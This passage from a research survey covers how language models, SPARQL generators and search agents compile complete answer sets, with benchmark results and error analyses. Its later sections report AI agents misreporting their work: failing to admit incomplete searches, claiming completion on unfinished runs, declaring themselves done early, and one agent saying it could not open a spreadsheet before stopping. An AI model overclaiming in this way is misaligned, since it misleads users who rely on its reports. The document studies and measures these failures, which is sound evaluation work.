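In the simplest design, the model writes the complete query without exploring the database first. Walter and Bast (2025), in *GRASP*, explain why this is hard, using the question "Who was the Governor of Ohio by the end of 2011?" The model has to know that Wikidata has a single entity for the office of governor of Ohio, and that the dates are attached to the statement that a person held it. It also has to allow for a missing end date, because a sitting governor doesn't have one. Models often remember common P numbers, but Wikidata has too many entities for them to memorize every Q number. When GPT-4o wrote queries for Liu and colleagues' test questions without looking anything up, its F1 was 3.9 percent.

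Newer systems give the model more help. *SPARQL-LLM* (2025) describes a system that finds similar example queries and relevant parts of the database's structure, has the model write a query, and then checks and refines it. According to *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (2026), the system won that contest with an F1 of 0.72 on English questions about DBpedia, 0.78 on Spanish ones, and 0.85 on English questions about corporate data. The model calls cost less than three dollars in total.

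UniQGen, which Wang and colleagues presented in May 2026, searches for the right combination of conditions. It starts from the entities in the question and collects facts up to about three links away. A model picks the relevant facts and turns them into candidate conditions. The search then has two stages:

1. Start with a query that enforces every condition. If expected answers are missing from the result, drop one condition at a time.
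2. Start again from single conditions and combine them until the result contains no unexpected answers.

This works because, when conditions are joined only by "and", dropping a condition never removes results and adding one never introduces new results. Negation breaks this rule, so UniQGen checks negations and counts later.

The "expected answers" can come from a language model's reply to the question. If that reply omits a member, nothing prompts the first stage to drop a condition that excludes it. The second stage may even exclude the member as unexpected.

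UniQGen still scores well on GrailQA, with an F1 of 0.874, compared with 0.833 for Pangu, a system trained on the benchmark, and 0.306 for a single prompt to GPT-4o. But the 0.874 comes from taking the better of UniQGen's two queries for each question, which a user without the reference answers might not be able to do. The first-stage query alone gets 0.863. On WebQSP, UniQGen's SPARQL queries had a completeness of 0.94 but a precision of 0.79, so they found nearly every reference answer but also returned many extra items.

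### Exploring the graph step by step

The agent from Liu and colleagues explores Wikidata while it writes a query. It can search for names, open an entity's page, see examples of how a property is used, and run trial queries. The test questions come from a forum where Wikidata users ask for help with queries, and are much harder than those in most benchmarks. The average query has about nine clauses, compared with fewer than three in a Wikidata version of WebQSP.

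GRASP gives a model similar tools but works with any knowledge base that accepts SPARQL. In one version, the model also reviews its final query and can try again. The table gives F1 in percent.

| System | Model | Forum questions | QALD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query, nothing looked up | GPT-4o | 3.9 | – |
| SPINACH agent, as published | GPT-4o | 45.3 | 69.5 |
| SPINACH agent, rescored | GPT-4o | 39.2 | 71.0 |
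| GRASP | GPT-4.1 | 40.8 | 72.5 |
| GRASP with review | GPT-4.1 | 42.6 | 70.6 |

Walter and Bast rescored the SPINACH agent's answers with the same rules and questions they used for GRASP, so the last three rows are the fairest comparison, and they show little difference between the two agents. Exploring the data first clearly works better than writing a query without looking at it, but with an F1 of 45.3 percent, many answers are still incomplete. The SPINACH agent returned exactly the right set for only 16.4 percent of the forum questions.

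These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better. On 100 QALD-10 questions, GRASP already reached 82.3 percent with o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025.

Part of the difficulty is learning the conventions of a particular benchmark. Giving GPT-4.1 mini three similar questions with their queries raised GRASP's F1 on WebQSP from 46 to 71 percent, but raised it by only about one point on QALD-10.

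*SAGA* (Zhang and Tsuda, 2026) adds a type check. Many Wikidata properties specify what they apply to, such as people or countries. The system removes properties that can't apply to the entity before the list goes to the model, and keeps any property without this information. For "Where are both *The Call of the Wild* and *White Fang* set?", it removed about half of each novel's properties. The model then wrote a query that listed the settings of both books, grouped the rows by place, and kept the places the books share.

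SAGA had the highest F1 in all nine of its tests. On the Wikidata tests, it beat the next-best system by 2.4 to 20.3 points. It also returned fewer empty results.

Some agents explore without writing a complete query. Terrenzi and Ayvaz's agent can't intersect two lists directly, so it builds collections of results and has a second model check each result against each further condition. On ComplexWebQuestions, its Hits@1 was 85 percent when no collection had more than five rows, but 42 percent when one had more than 500. Filtering 2,000 records takes 32 requests to the second model, and the agent may make only 25 per question. A database could intersect two collections of that size with a single query. Wrong steps early in the search may explain some of the drop in Hits@1, since they can also produce huge collections.

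### Collecting items and combining them in code

In the third design, the model gathers the relevant records and a program filters, intersects or counts them. This design suits data that is spread over several sources or that someone has to read before a program can use it.

*LifeAgentBench* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured data gathering and question answering separately. Its 22,573 questions concern 100 people's records of diet, sleep, exercise and mood. One asks on how many days a person exceeded both an activity and a sleep threshold, which requires an intersection and a count.

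In one setup, a model wrote an SQL query to fetch the evidence and then answered from the result. The query returned all the necessary evidence 29 percent of the time on average across 13 models, and 56 percent of the time for the best, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the evidence was complete, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered correctly 91 percent of the time and GPT-4o 96 percent. For these two models, the main difficulty was retrieving the right records.

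Tian and colleagues also built an agent that divides a question into parts, fetches records for each, and uses tools for the arithmetic. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, it answered 52.8 percent of the questions that combined all four kinds of record. It answered 43.7 percent without the computation tools and 38.8 percent without dividing the question. Dividing the question, which keeps parts of it from being missed, therefore helped more than exact arithmetic.

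### When the data is messy

Companies often keep their data in several databases that are hard to combine. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Data Agent Benchmark, which tests models under these conditions. It has 104 questions about 17 datasets, and each question requires at least two databases. One is how many software vulnerabilities published in 2023 are on a US government list of exploited flaws and also affect an Apache product.

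The benchmark also reproduces common faults in company data. The same book may have the identifier bid_123 in one database and bref_123 in another. A program that intersects the raw identifiers will correctly find no match, even though the book is in both databases. Amounts of money may be written as "1.5M" in one row and in words in the next.

| Agent | One attempt | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 57% | $484 |
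| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a simple tool loop | 52% | $294 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Code | 48% | $705 |

The percentages are averages over five attempts at each question. Even when a question counted as correct if any of the five attempts succeeded, the best agent got only 70 percent right. On the dataset with the vulnerability question, no agent got more than 18 percent right on a single attempt.

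The scoring is also lenient. When the answer is a list, the grader checks that every reference item appears in the reply and ignores any extra items. A stricter check could only lower the scores.

Ma and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the agents' failed attempts by cause. Of the attempts that ended in a wrong answer, it attributed 57 percent to faulty implementation, 31 percent to a wrong plan, and 11 percent to the wrong choice of data. In one implementation error, a program searched for the word MALE and also matched FEMALE. In one planning error, an agent averaged the books' average ratings instead of all the individual ratings.

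A second model, GPT-5.4, attributed 44 percent to implementation and 42 percent to planning, so it is unclear which is more common. Choosing the wrong data was much rarer in both models' classifications. With the health records, by contrast, the main problem was fetching complete evidence. The two findings are compatible because a query can use the right tables and still miss rows.

Newer results are higher, though none is directly comparable. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (Torres and Mills, 2026) reports 94.7 percent on an earlier, 54-question version of the benchmark. A reference agent using Claude Opus 4.6 got 55.5 percent on the same version. Torres and Mills's system learns in advance which columns in different databases play the same role, such as buyer_id and customer_id, and gives the agent the relevant columns. Much of the difficulty may therefore come from unfamiliar data,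 and an organisation could map its data once and reuse the map. But the benchmark is public, so developers can adjust a system to it, and the result may not carry over to a company's own databases.

*DataSpace* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) requires each answer to be a complete table, drawn from databases, files, documents and media. The best accuracy was 66.3 percent. Changing the harness (the software that runs the model and its tools) while keeping the same model changed the score by up to 15.4 points, so a data agent's score reflects the harness as well as the model.

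### Errors that a query can hide

A faulty query usually runs without complaint. The table lists common errors, mostly for the query "science-fiction films shot in England".

| Error | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | The genre "science fiction" instead of "science-fiction film" | Few or no results |
| Wrong property | Where a film is set instead of where it was shot | A plausible list with some odd members |
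| Missed subclass or smaller place | The query asks for England but the record gives London | Well-known members are missing |
| Duplicate rows | A film with two English locations | The count is higher than the number of titles |
| Dropped condition | The query has no line for the genre | Too many results, many of them in other genres |
| Added condition | The query accepts only books when the question asks for any publication | Whole types of item are missing |
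| Negation over missing data | A film with no recorded location counts as "not shot in England" | Results with blank fields |
| False "none" | The query uses a property that doesn't exist | No rows, or a count of zero |

Property errors seem to be the most common cause of complete failure. Liu and colleagues examined 20 questions on which their agent had an F1 below 0.05. Problems with properties caused 40 percent of these failures, and queries too complicated for the model to write caused 30 percent. Because they looked only at near-zero scores, they would have missed most errors that leave out only part of a set, such as an overlooked subclass.

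Choosing the right identifier is hard partly because Wikidata labels are "far from unique", as *GRISP* (2026) notes. Wikidata may also store the same kind of fact in several ways. Walter and Bast found that models sometimes chose the wrong one and tended to invent properties instead of searching for them, even after their queries had failed.

Subclasses and smaller places require the query to follow links. This line finds films shot in England or in any place that Wikidata records as part of it:

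```
?film wdt:P915/wdt:P131* wd:Q21 .
```

P915 is the filming location, P131 links a place to the larger area that contains it, and Q21 is England. The asterisk makes the database follow P131 any number of times, including zero. Including places within England means that a film shot in both London and Leeds matches twice, so the query now needs DISTINCT to remove the duplicate.

Negation is harder because small differences in a query's wording change how it handles missing data. A query for films with no English location on record includes *Moon* if its location is missing, which is the closed-world mistake described earlier. A query for films with a location other than England leaves out *Moon* but includes a film shot in both England and Spain, because the Spanish location matches. A safer query requires at least one recorded location and no English one, which relies on the partial completeness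 assumption.

An empty result can mean that the set is empty, the data is missing, or the query is wrong. One version of the tetany query that Wang and colleagues discuss finds nothing because it uses a relation name like "treats" instead of the database's name, "indicated for".

Agents are often designed to treat an empty result as a mistake. If the SPINACH agent tries to finish after a query with no results, the program sends it back to an earlier step. UniQGen discards any condition that matches nothing in the database. Both rules catch many errors, but they make it hard to answer "none" when that is correct. For example, if no film met one of the conditions, UniQGen would drop that condition and could return films that don't belong in the answer.

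The benchmarks don't reveal this problem because Liu and colleagues kept only forum queries that returned results, and Walter and Bast excluded questions with empty reference answers. A check for empty results can also miss a count over an empty set, because the query returns one row containing a zero.

We can test an empty intersection by running each condition separately. If the database returns many science-fiction films and many films shot in England, both conditions at least match something. We can then look for a film we know belongs in both lists, such as *Alien*. If it is missing from either list, the empty result is probably due to missing data or a faulty condition.

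### Do tools solve the problem?

The case for giving models tools is strong. On Liu and colleagues' forum questions, GPT-4o had an F1 of 4.0 percent when it answered from memory and 45.3 percent when it could explore Wikidata and write queries. A database can intersect two lists of 100,000 titles as reliably as two lists of four, and it avoids the errors that models make when they compare or count long lists themselves. Someone who knows the query language can also check the query for mistakes, such as a missing genre condition, whereas a list from memory doesn't show how the model chose its members.

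But the database answers the query, which may not match the question. An ambiguous question may have no single correct query. Walter and Bast found ambiguous questions for which the reference query and the model's query were both reasonable but returned different sets.

Exactness also depends on what the database contains. Tian and colleagues removed missing and abnormal values from the health records before testing, so even the score of 56 percent for complete evidence comes from unusually clean data. Most knowledge-base benchmarks can't reveal such gaps either, because their reference answers come from the same database that the system queries.

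Exact computation can make gaps in a database harder to notice. A count of 217 looks more certain than "about 200", even if the database lacks a tenth of the members. If Wikidata doesn't list a film's shooting location, a better query won't help, and the system has to look elsewhere, such as on the open web.

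## How complete are the lists that search agents compile?

When a database lacks a film's shooting location, a search agent can look for it on the web. The agent searches, reads the results, adds any new members to its list, and then searches again. It can reword a search that found little, so it doesn't depend on a single retrieval.

The hard part of compiling a complete list is knowing when to stop, because completeness depends on items the agent hasn't seen. Suppose an agent looking for science-fiction films shot in England has gone through the productions of three English studios and found 60 films. It can't tell from those 60 whether a fourth studio would add any more. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as telling "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist". When a question has a single answer, the agent can check its answer against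 the question and stop if it fits.

### Four outcomes

DeepSearchQA is a benchmark of 900 hand-written questions, most of which need several searches. One question, an intersection of three sets, asks for every country with a population between 1 and 2 million, a life expectancy of at least 75 years and a measles immunization rate of at least 85 percent, according to World Bank data from 2023. The questions name a date or a fixed source so that the answers stay the same, although the web pages may change or disappear. Reviewers researched each question without seeing the proposed answer, and Gupta and colleagues dropped any question that proved ambiguous.

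Each answer falls into one of four categories. The examples use the film club, whose science-fiction films shot in England are *2001*, *Alien* and *Moon*.

| Category | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | Every reference member and nothing else | *2001*, *Alien*, *Moon* |
| Correct with extraneous answers | Every reference member, plus wrong items | All six films on the shelf |
| Partially correct | Some reference members, but not all | *Alien*, *The Matrix* |
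| Fully incorrect | No reference members | *Casablanca* |

The first category is the same as exact set match. The next table gives the first published results in percent. The "partially correct" figures are 100 minus the sum of the other three categories.

| System | Fully correct | Extraneous answers | Partially correct | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1 | 10.3 | 13.7 | 10.0 | 81.9 |
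| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2 | 8.1 | 12.6 | 14.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5 | 59.4 | 6.6 | 14.1 | 19.9 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.6 | 9.9 | 20.8 | 12.8 | 76.9 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2 | 11.7 | 23.9 | 20.1 | 66.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.0 | 4.2 | 21.2 | 50.7 | 40.2 |

The best agent stopped too early in 13.7 percent of its answers, finding only some of the members, and in another 10.3 percent it found every member but added wrong items. The two main scores, the share of perfect answers and F1, can rank agents differently. GPT-5 produced more perfect answers than Gemini 3 Pro but had a lower F1 because it failed completely more often.

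The Gemini agent answered 67 percent of questions fully correctly with one attempt, 75 percent with two and 86 percent with eight. A question probably counted as solved if any attempt was right, so a user without the reference answer would still have to work out which of the eight lists to trust.

Some failures had little to do with searching. GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that apparently held all the airport statistics it needed, replied that it couldn't open Excel files, and stopped. The Gemini agent found the same data, kept looking elsewhere, and got part of the answer. On another question, GPT-5 Pro found the right list of botanists whose papers were in a library but didn't remove those who had held a certain professorship. Gupta and colleagues class this as a failure to stop properly, though it looks more like a filtering mistake.

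Scores have risen since then. In April 2026, the Gemini agent still led the public leaderboard with an F1 of 81.9, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. By July, the Chinese company Moonshot was reporting an F1 of 95.0 for its model Kimi K3, according to LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* (2026). Anthropic reported 94.2 percent for Claude Mythos 5, probably also an F1 score, according to thezvi's blog review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

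Exact matches remain less common. OpenRouter (2026), a service that offers access to many models, ran DeepSearchQA in August and counted only complete lists with no extra items. Its best combination, Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 rounds of searching, scored 77.0 percent, so almost a quarter of the lists had something missing or wrong. Developers may be moving to other tests. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists two other benchmarks under agentic search, perhaps because DeepSearchQA scores have little room to rise.

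### When one page lists the members

The search is easier if one page already lists the whole set. For example, an agent looking for the winners of an election can copy every name from the results page and then stop searching.

*WideSearch*, a 2025 benchmark, has 200 hand-made tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. In each task, the agent has to find a set of items and fill in a table of facts about them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest in an August test by OpenRouter (2026), with an Item F1 of 84.0 percent. Item F1 gives credit for partly correct tables, while the benchmark's strictest score requires every cell to be right.

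A Korean counterpart, *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026), reports how well agents find the members of a list separately from how well they fill in the details. It contains 228 tables about subjects such as TV seasons, dynasties and sports leagues. One table requires the winner in each of 17 Korean provinces in two rounds of local elections, along with details such as party, turnout and the winner's age, so it has 34 rows when complete.

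An agent built each reference table by searching the web. A second agent then compiled the list of members again from the question alone, and Jeong kept the table only if the two lists agreed closely. This comparison catches members that one agent missed by chance, but not members that both missed, for example because both relied on the same incomplete page.

The table shows results, in percent, for five of the twenty models. A row counts as complete only if the member and all its details are right.

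| Model | F1 for members | F1 for complete rows | Tables with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8 | 53.7 | 19.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.1 | 52.9 | 16.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.6 | 51.6 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.4 | 45.0 | 12.3 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 32.4 | 16.2 | 4.0 |

The leading models found nearly all the members but got at least one detail wrong in about half of the rows. Such mistakes could also make an intersection wrong. If the election question had asked only for winners under 60, a wrong age could have added a person to the list or left one out.

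The scores for members are probably high because every table has a main page for its members. Jeong distinguishes 27 tables whose contents all appear on one page from 201 that require the agent to look up some details elsewhere. In the election example, the names and parties are on the results page, but the ages are in separate biographies. GPT-5.5's F1 for complete rows was 75.1 percent on single-page tables and 50.8 percent on the others, although the single-page tables were also the easiest in other ways.

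Larger sets were no harder. The average F1 for complete rows was 35 percent both for tables of 8 to 15 rows and for tables of more than 30, which were often sports seasons with a regular structure. Models that searched more didn't get better results either. Qwen3.6-35B made an average of 66 tool calls per table and had the lowest score for finding members, while GPT-5.5 made 33. But these are different models, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.5 would have done better with more searches.

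Sets that an agent has to assemble from many sources seem to be much harder. WANDR, a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, has 500 tasks that require broad searches and evidence for each answer. It has no reference sets, so the grader opens the cited pages and checks them. According to MarkTechPost's *Perplexity AI Releases WANDR*, the best system, Perplexity's own, had an F1 of 0.363 on the more lenient of two scores and 0.133 on the stricter one. The two biggest problems were finding the items and providing complete evidence for them.

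### Searching a closed collection

On the open web, nobody can be sure how many members an agent missed, so *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tests agents on closed collections in which every document already has a label. The ten collections cover fact-checking, programming, law and medicine, and range from 4,676 to 290,956 documents. One task is to find every medical paper that reports a certain drug reaction, such as kidney injury. Another is to find every legal passage that cites a certain case, with the name of the case hidden. The matching documents make up 3.7 to 8.4 percent of a collection.

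For each task, Zhang and colleagues drew ten random samples, each containing half of the collection, so every agent had 100 runs. The agents could search the files and write and run programs, but had no internet access. Two agents used OpenAI models with OpenAI's Codex software, and the third used Claude Opus 5.5 with Anthropic's Claude Code. The baseline was a simple program that had GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper and weaker model, read every document.

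| System | Precision | Completeness | Tokens used ÷ tokens in the collection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Codex | 64.9% | 62.8% | 0.06 | $36 |
| GPT-6 Astra with Codex | 65.0% | 69.6% | 0.08 | $173 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Code | 60.9% | 81.9% | 2.56 | $317 |
| GPT-6 Luna, reading everything | 43.5% | 80.8% | 1.61 | $29 |

The costs appear to cover one pass over all ten tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best F1, 64.4 percent, which is the average of the F1 scores for its individual runs. The harmonic mean of its average precision and completeness in the table is higher, at 69.9 percent.

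The baseline's lists were almost as complete as Claude Opus 5.5's at less than a tenth of the cost, but more than half of the items in them were wrong. If 4.5 percent of the documents are members, the baseline would have wrongly accepted only about 5 percent of the non-members.

A stronger model could filter the baseline's results, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. On the same assumption, the baseline returns only about 8 percent of the documents, so checking them again would take fairly little compute. Filtering could raise precision but couldn't recover the 19 percent of members that the baseline missed.

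When the agents received just 100 documents, half of them members, their F1 was 93 to 94 percent, so judging single documents was not the main difficulty.

The two Codex agents' completeness fell sharply as the collections grew, from 80 and 84 percent with a tenth of each collection to 48 and 53 percent with the full collections. Claude Opus 5.5's completeness fell only from 84 to 81 percent. Precision changed little for all three agents, so a user who spot-checked the listed items would not have noticed that the Codex agents were missing more members.

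### Writing rules or reading documents

The agents differed mainly in how much they read. The Codex agents usually read a small sample, wrote a program with rules for spotting members, and ran it on the whole collection. They then checked some of the matches and revised the rules.

In the largest task, GPT-6.1 Sol had to find statements that contradict their accompanying passages. It began by printing 295 of the 290,956 documents, then wrote rules to detect signs of contradiction, such as negations and mismatched dates. After several revisions, it returned 3,260 documents, of which 2,057 were correct. Its precision was therefore 63 percent, but it found only 18 percent of the roughly 11,600 correct documents.

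The model never read almost 99 percent of the documents. The rules can still find members among these, and 1,523 of the 2,057 correct documents were unread. But a contradiction may not contain any word that signals it. In a similar task, one claim had swapped two reviewers' ratings. GPT-6 Astra's rule compared the words in the claim with those in the evidence and wrongly discarded a document because both ratings appeared in both texts.

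Running code can also give a false sense of certainty. In the programming task, GPT-6.1 Sol had to find programs that an online judge had rejected. It ran each program on the sample inputs supplied with its problem, but 221 of the 305 rejected programs passed those tests and failed only on hidden ones. GPT-6.1 Sol missed 197 of these.

In 99 of its 100 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 instead divided the reading among sub-agents, which are copies of a model that each handle part of the work. It typically used more than 50. To save money, Zhang and colleagues allowed only a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, as a sub-agent. On the contradiction task, Opus split the collection into 179 parts and had the sub-agents judge every document, which raised completeness to 80 percent.

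This method produced errors when Opus combined the results. Opus had told the sub-agents to mark documents as contradictions, uncertain or irrelevant, and they marked 5,161 as uncertain. Opus looked at 30 of these and then accepted them all, so the final list had a precision of 55 percent. On a task to find medical errors in notes, Opus told the sub-agents to expect an error in about half of the notes, when the true share was 3.8 percent. They found nearly all the errors, but about half of the notes they flagged contained none.

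Even Opus didn't read everything on the three tasks with the most total text. It used keywords to select documents or excerpts for its sub-agents. Most of the legal passages it missed never reached a model. On the drug-reaction task, most of the missed papers passed the keyword filter, but the sub-agents rated them below the cutoff Opus had chosen.

The model and the software changed together, so the results don't show that Claude models are inherently more thorough than OpenAI's. A Codex agent that divided up the reading might do as well. But the method clearly matters, since agents returned a member 91 percent of the time when most of its text appeared in what they read.

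### Does the agent check every condition?

The MExAS tasks mostly test each document against one condition. An intersection also requires checking every candidate against all the conditions. An agent might search for science-fiction films and for films shot in England, then copy its answer from the first list without using the second, even though both conditions appear in its search log.

*SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect this. A program splits the agent's log into separate searches, and a language model traces which results the agent used in later searches and in the answer. These links are drawn as arrows in a diagram, from each search to the steps that relied on it. Compared with 100 diagrams drawn by people, the automatic diagrams had an F1 of 0.86 for the arrows.

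If a question's conditions can be checked independently, Sang and colleagues calculate:

coverage = conditions used in searches that directly support the answer / all conditions in the question

In the film example, coverage is 1/2. Counting every search in the log would give 2/2 and hide the omission.

They applied the method to 1,350 runs by five agents, based on GPT-5 and open models of around 30 billion parameters. On 70 questions with independent conditions, coverage predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. Counting conditions that appeared anywhere in the log lowered the AUROC to 0.57. On questions where one condition has to be resolved before the next, a similar measure had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.46 when conditions anywhere in the log counted. Searching for a condition therefore does little to predict a right answer unless the agent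 uses what it finds.

These figures show that answers are more often wrong when agents leave conditions unused, but not how often agents do this. Most of the questions have a single answer, so the method doesn't test whether an agent checked every member of a list.

An agent can also look up a condition and ignore the result. In one run, an agent settled early on the singer Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic, and kept collecting evidence about them even after finding facts that contradicted the question. Its searches covered the conditions well, so it got a good score despite the wrong answer. For a set query, an evaluator would therefore need a table showing whether each candidate meets each condition, with the evidence for each entry.

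Reading an agent's log is not a reliable way to tell whether its answers are right. GPT-5.2 read complete logs and judged the answers correctly 74 percent of the time. A simple score was correct 78 percent of the time by combining coverage with two other measures, one of which is whether the agent relied on facts from memory that it never looked up.

### When agents stop, and what they admit

Agents often stop for reasons unrelated to what they have found. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a study in which search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5 percent of runs. Another study it cites found that models may decide when to stop by counting turns instead of checking for a decisive fact.

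Agents can also search for too long. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested agents with a source that kept failing. With a known limit of eight or sixteen actions, the agents typically answered at the last action allowed. Under the higher limit, they made about twice as many tool calls with no more success. They kept searching even when given a running count of the useless results. A higher limit may therefore only delay the answer, and an agent that uses every action hasn't necessarily searched well.

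Shopping agents also have to decide when to stop searching. In *CAVEAT* (2026), agents searched more widely when they succeeded than when they failed, but in both cases they often said they had searched enough. In all 50 of its failures on the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought a product that met the requirements but wasn't the best. An agent compiling a list could make the same mistake by treating a first page of valid members as the whole set.

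An agent may not say in its final message that its list is incomplete. The Codex agents in MExAS compiled the least complete lists and had usually read only a small part of the collection, but in 184 of their 200 runs they never acknowledged that their search was not exhaustive. Claude Opus 5.5, which read far more, said in 72 of its 100 runs that the results might be incomplete, and in another 27 it mentioned only some limitation.

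*BABA-Bench* (2026) found similar overclaiming among agents that handle cases on behalf of patients. Of the 717 final summaries that clearly claimed the work was complete, 32 percent came from unfinished runs. Most unfinished runs ended because the agent declared itself done, and only about a fifth reached the limit on actions.

One remedy is to have a second process decide whether the agent may stop. In *Marco DeepResearch*, Zhu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained an agent for questions with one correct answer. It checks each proposed answer and can keep searching, up to a limit of 600 tool calls. With a list, such checks could remove false members but not find missing ones.

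To find out what is missing, an agent has to look outside its list. In a closed collection, it could read a random sample of the documents it left out. After GPT-6.1 Sol returned 3,260 documents in the contradiction task, 287,696 remained, and about 9,560 of them were members. That is 3.3 percent, so a random sample of 300 would have contained about ten:

estimated members missed = 10/300 × 287,696 ≈ 9,600

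Such a sample is about as large as the one the agent read at the start, and it would have shown that most of the set was missing. The estimate is rough, because another sample might easily contain six or fifteen members. The agent would also have to check each apparent member carefully, since wrongly accepting even 3 percent of the other documents would nearly double the estimate.

An agent searching the open web can't randomly sample the pages it hasn't read, because it has no complete list of them. It can only try searches that differ from its earlier ones, such as searches for other studios or in other languages, and report which ones it tried. If these turn up no new films, its list is more likely to be complete, but an obscure film may still not appear in any of the results.

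## How can an evaluator tell recall errors from set-reasoning errors?

An agent can miss a film because it never found the film's page, or because it read the page and then left the film off its list. Both errors lower completeness by the same amount. An evaluator can tell them apart by changing what the model is given and checking which mistakes disappear.

### One query under different conditions

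KITAB, a collection of book queries from 2023, is still a good model for this kind of test. Each of its 12,989 queries is for an author's books that meet one or two conditions, for example Toni Morrison's books first published between 1970 and 1980. Other conditions concern the first or last letter of the title, its number of words, or whether it contains the name of a person or city. The correct answer is therefore the intersection of the author's books with the books that meet the conditions.

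Abdin and colleagues gave GPT-4 the queries in three ways. The table shows its results on queries with one condition besides the author.

| What the model had | Precision | Completeness | Exact set match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its memory | 51% | 24% | 8% |
| A list of the author's books that it first wrote from memory | 49% | 26% | 8% |
| The complete list of the author's books, with years | 78% | 70% | 31% |

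They also had it judge 400 single titles, half of which met the condition, and it got 80 percent right.

An evaluator can estimate the effect of missing facts by comparing a model's answers from memory with its answers when the prompt includes the complete list. GPT-4 missed 76 percent of the right books from memory and 30 percent with the list. By this measure, recall errors account for 46 of the 76 points, and set-reasoning errors for the other 30. One set-reasoning error came on a query for Gabriel García Márquez's titles that end in "a". The list in the prompt included *Love in the Time of Cholera* and *The Fragrance of Guava*, but GPT-4 answered *In Evil Hour* and *Of Love and Other Demons*.

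The self-made list, for which GPT-4 first writes out all of an author's books, tests whether the form of the query hinders recall. If GPT-4 could recall most of the books but couldn't retrieve them by last letter, listing them first should have helped. Completeness rose by only two points, and according to KITAB's records, 42 percent of the titles on these lists were not by the author.

The query's condition could also distort the model's list. Asked for books by Russell Fitzgibbon that start with "V", GPT-4 began with two titles about the Vatican that he didn't write. A list made in the same reply as the answer is therefore an unreliable record of what the model can recall.

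Testing one title at a time shows whether the model can apply the condition. GPT-4 made no mistakes about publication years in this test. When given the complete list, it missed 12 percent of the books from the right years, and 10 percent of the books it returned were from the wrong years. Since it could apply the condition to single titles, these errors came from handling many titles at once.

The conditions also had different output limits. GPT-4 could write at most 400 tokens when it answered from memory, 1,000 with the complete list, and 3,000 when it made its own list. It had to give a reason for each title, so 400 tokens were enough for perhaps ten books. Some of the books missing from its memory answers may not have fitted within the limit.

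### How later models changed

Microsoft repeated the test on newer models in *Eureka* (2024), which compares nine large models, and in the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), which introduces two small reasoning models. The table gives some of their results in percent. GPT-4o has the same scores in both, so the rows should be comparable.

| Model | Completeness from memory | Completeness with the list | Precision with the list |
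|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 23.3 | 69.2 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o | 20.3 | 69.2 | 84.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.6 | 68.9 | 87.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16.8 | 67.8 | 89.1 |
| Phi-4 | 8.2 | 68.1 | 88.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 4.9 | 74.8 | 93.8 |
| o3-mini | 4.2 | 76.1 | 94.0 |

The large models of 2024 returned fewer wrong titles than GPT-4 when they had the list, but they still left out almost a third of the right ones.

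The last three rows show that the two kinds of error can change independently. Phi-4-reasoning is Phi-4 after further training on worked solutions, mainly in mathematics and programming. This training improved its completeness with the list by almost seven points but lowered its completeness from memory. Its precision from memory rose from 19.3 to 23.2 percent, so it may have left out more titles it was unsure of rather than lost facts. o3-mini gave the most complete answers with the list and the least complete without it, so a closed-book test alone would not have shown how well it filters.

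Models omit more correct answers when a query has two conditions instead of one, even when they are given a list of every title and year. In *Eureka*, completeness with the list was 61 to 69 percent for queries with one condition and 49 to 59 percent for queries with two. The list supplied the same kind of facts in both cases, so the extra omissions are probably set-reasoning errors.

### Comparing three sets

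KITAB's averages show roughly how common each kind of error is, but not which error removed a particular book. For that, an evaluator can compare the model's answer with its own lists, item by item. To test an intersection of A and B:

1. Ask for all of A and all of B in separate conversations. Call the lists L(A) and L(B).
2. Have a program intersect them. Call the result K.
3. In a new conversation, ask directly for the items in both A and B. Call this answer L(A ∩ B).
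4. Compare K and L(A ∩ B) with the reference set, G.

Suppose G has ten members and K contains seven of them. If the direct answer includes five of those seven and none of the other three, recall lost three members and reasoning lost two. Completeness is the product of the two steps:

completeness = 7/10 × 5/7 = 0.50

The same comparison works for false members. Suppose the answer also contains four items that don't belong. One is on both of the model's lists, so at least one list is wrong, and correct filtering would still have included the item. Two are on only one list, which suggests the model ignored a condition. The fourth is on neither list, so the model probably made it up or misremembered it while answering. That makes two recall errors and two set-reasoning errors, and precision is 5/9, or 0.56.

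| Item | On the model's lists | In its direct answer | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True member | Both | No | Set reasoning |
| True member | One or neither | No | Recall |
| True member | One or neither | Yes | None, but the lists understate what the model can recall |
| False member | Both | Yes | Recall |
| False member | One | Yes | Set reasoning |
| False member | Neither | Yes | Recall |

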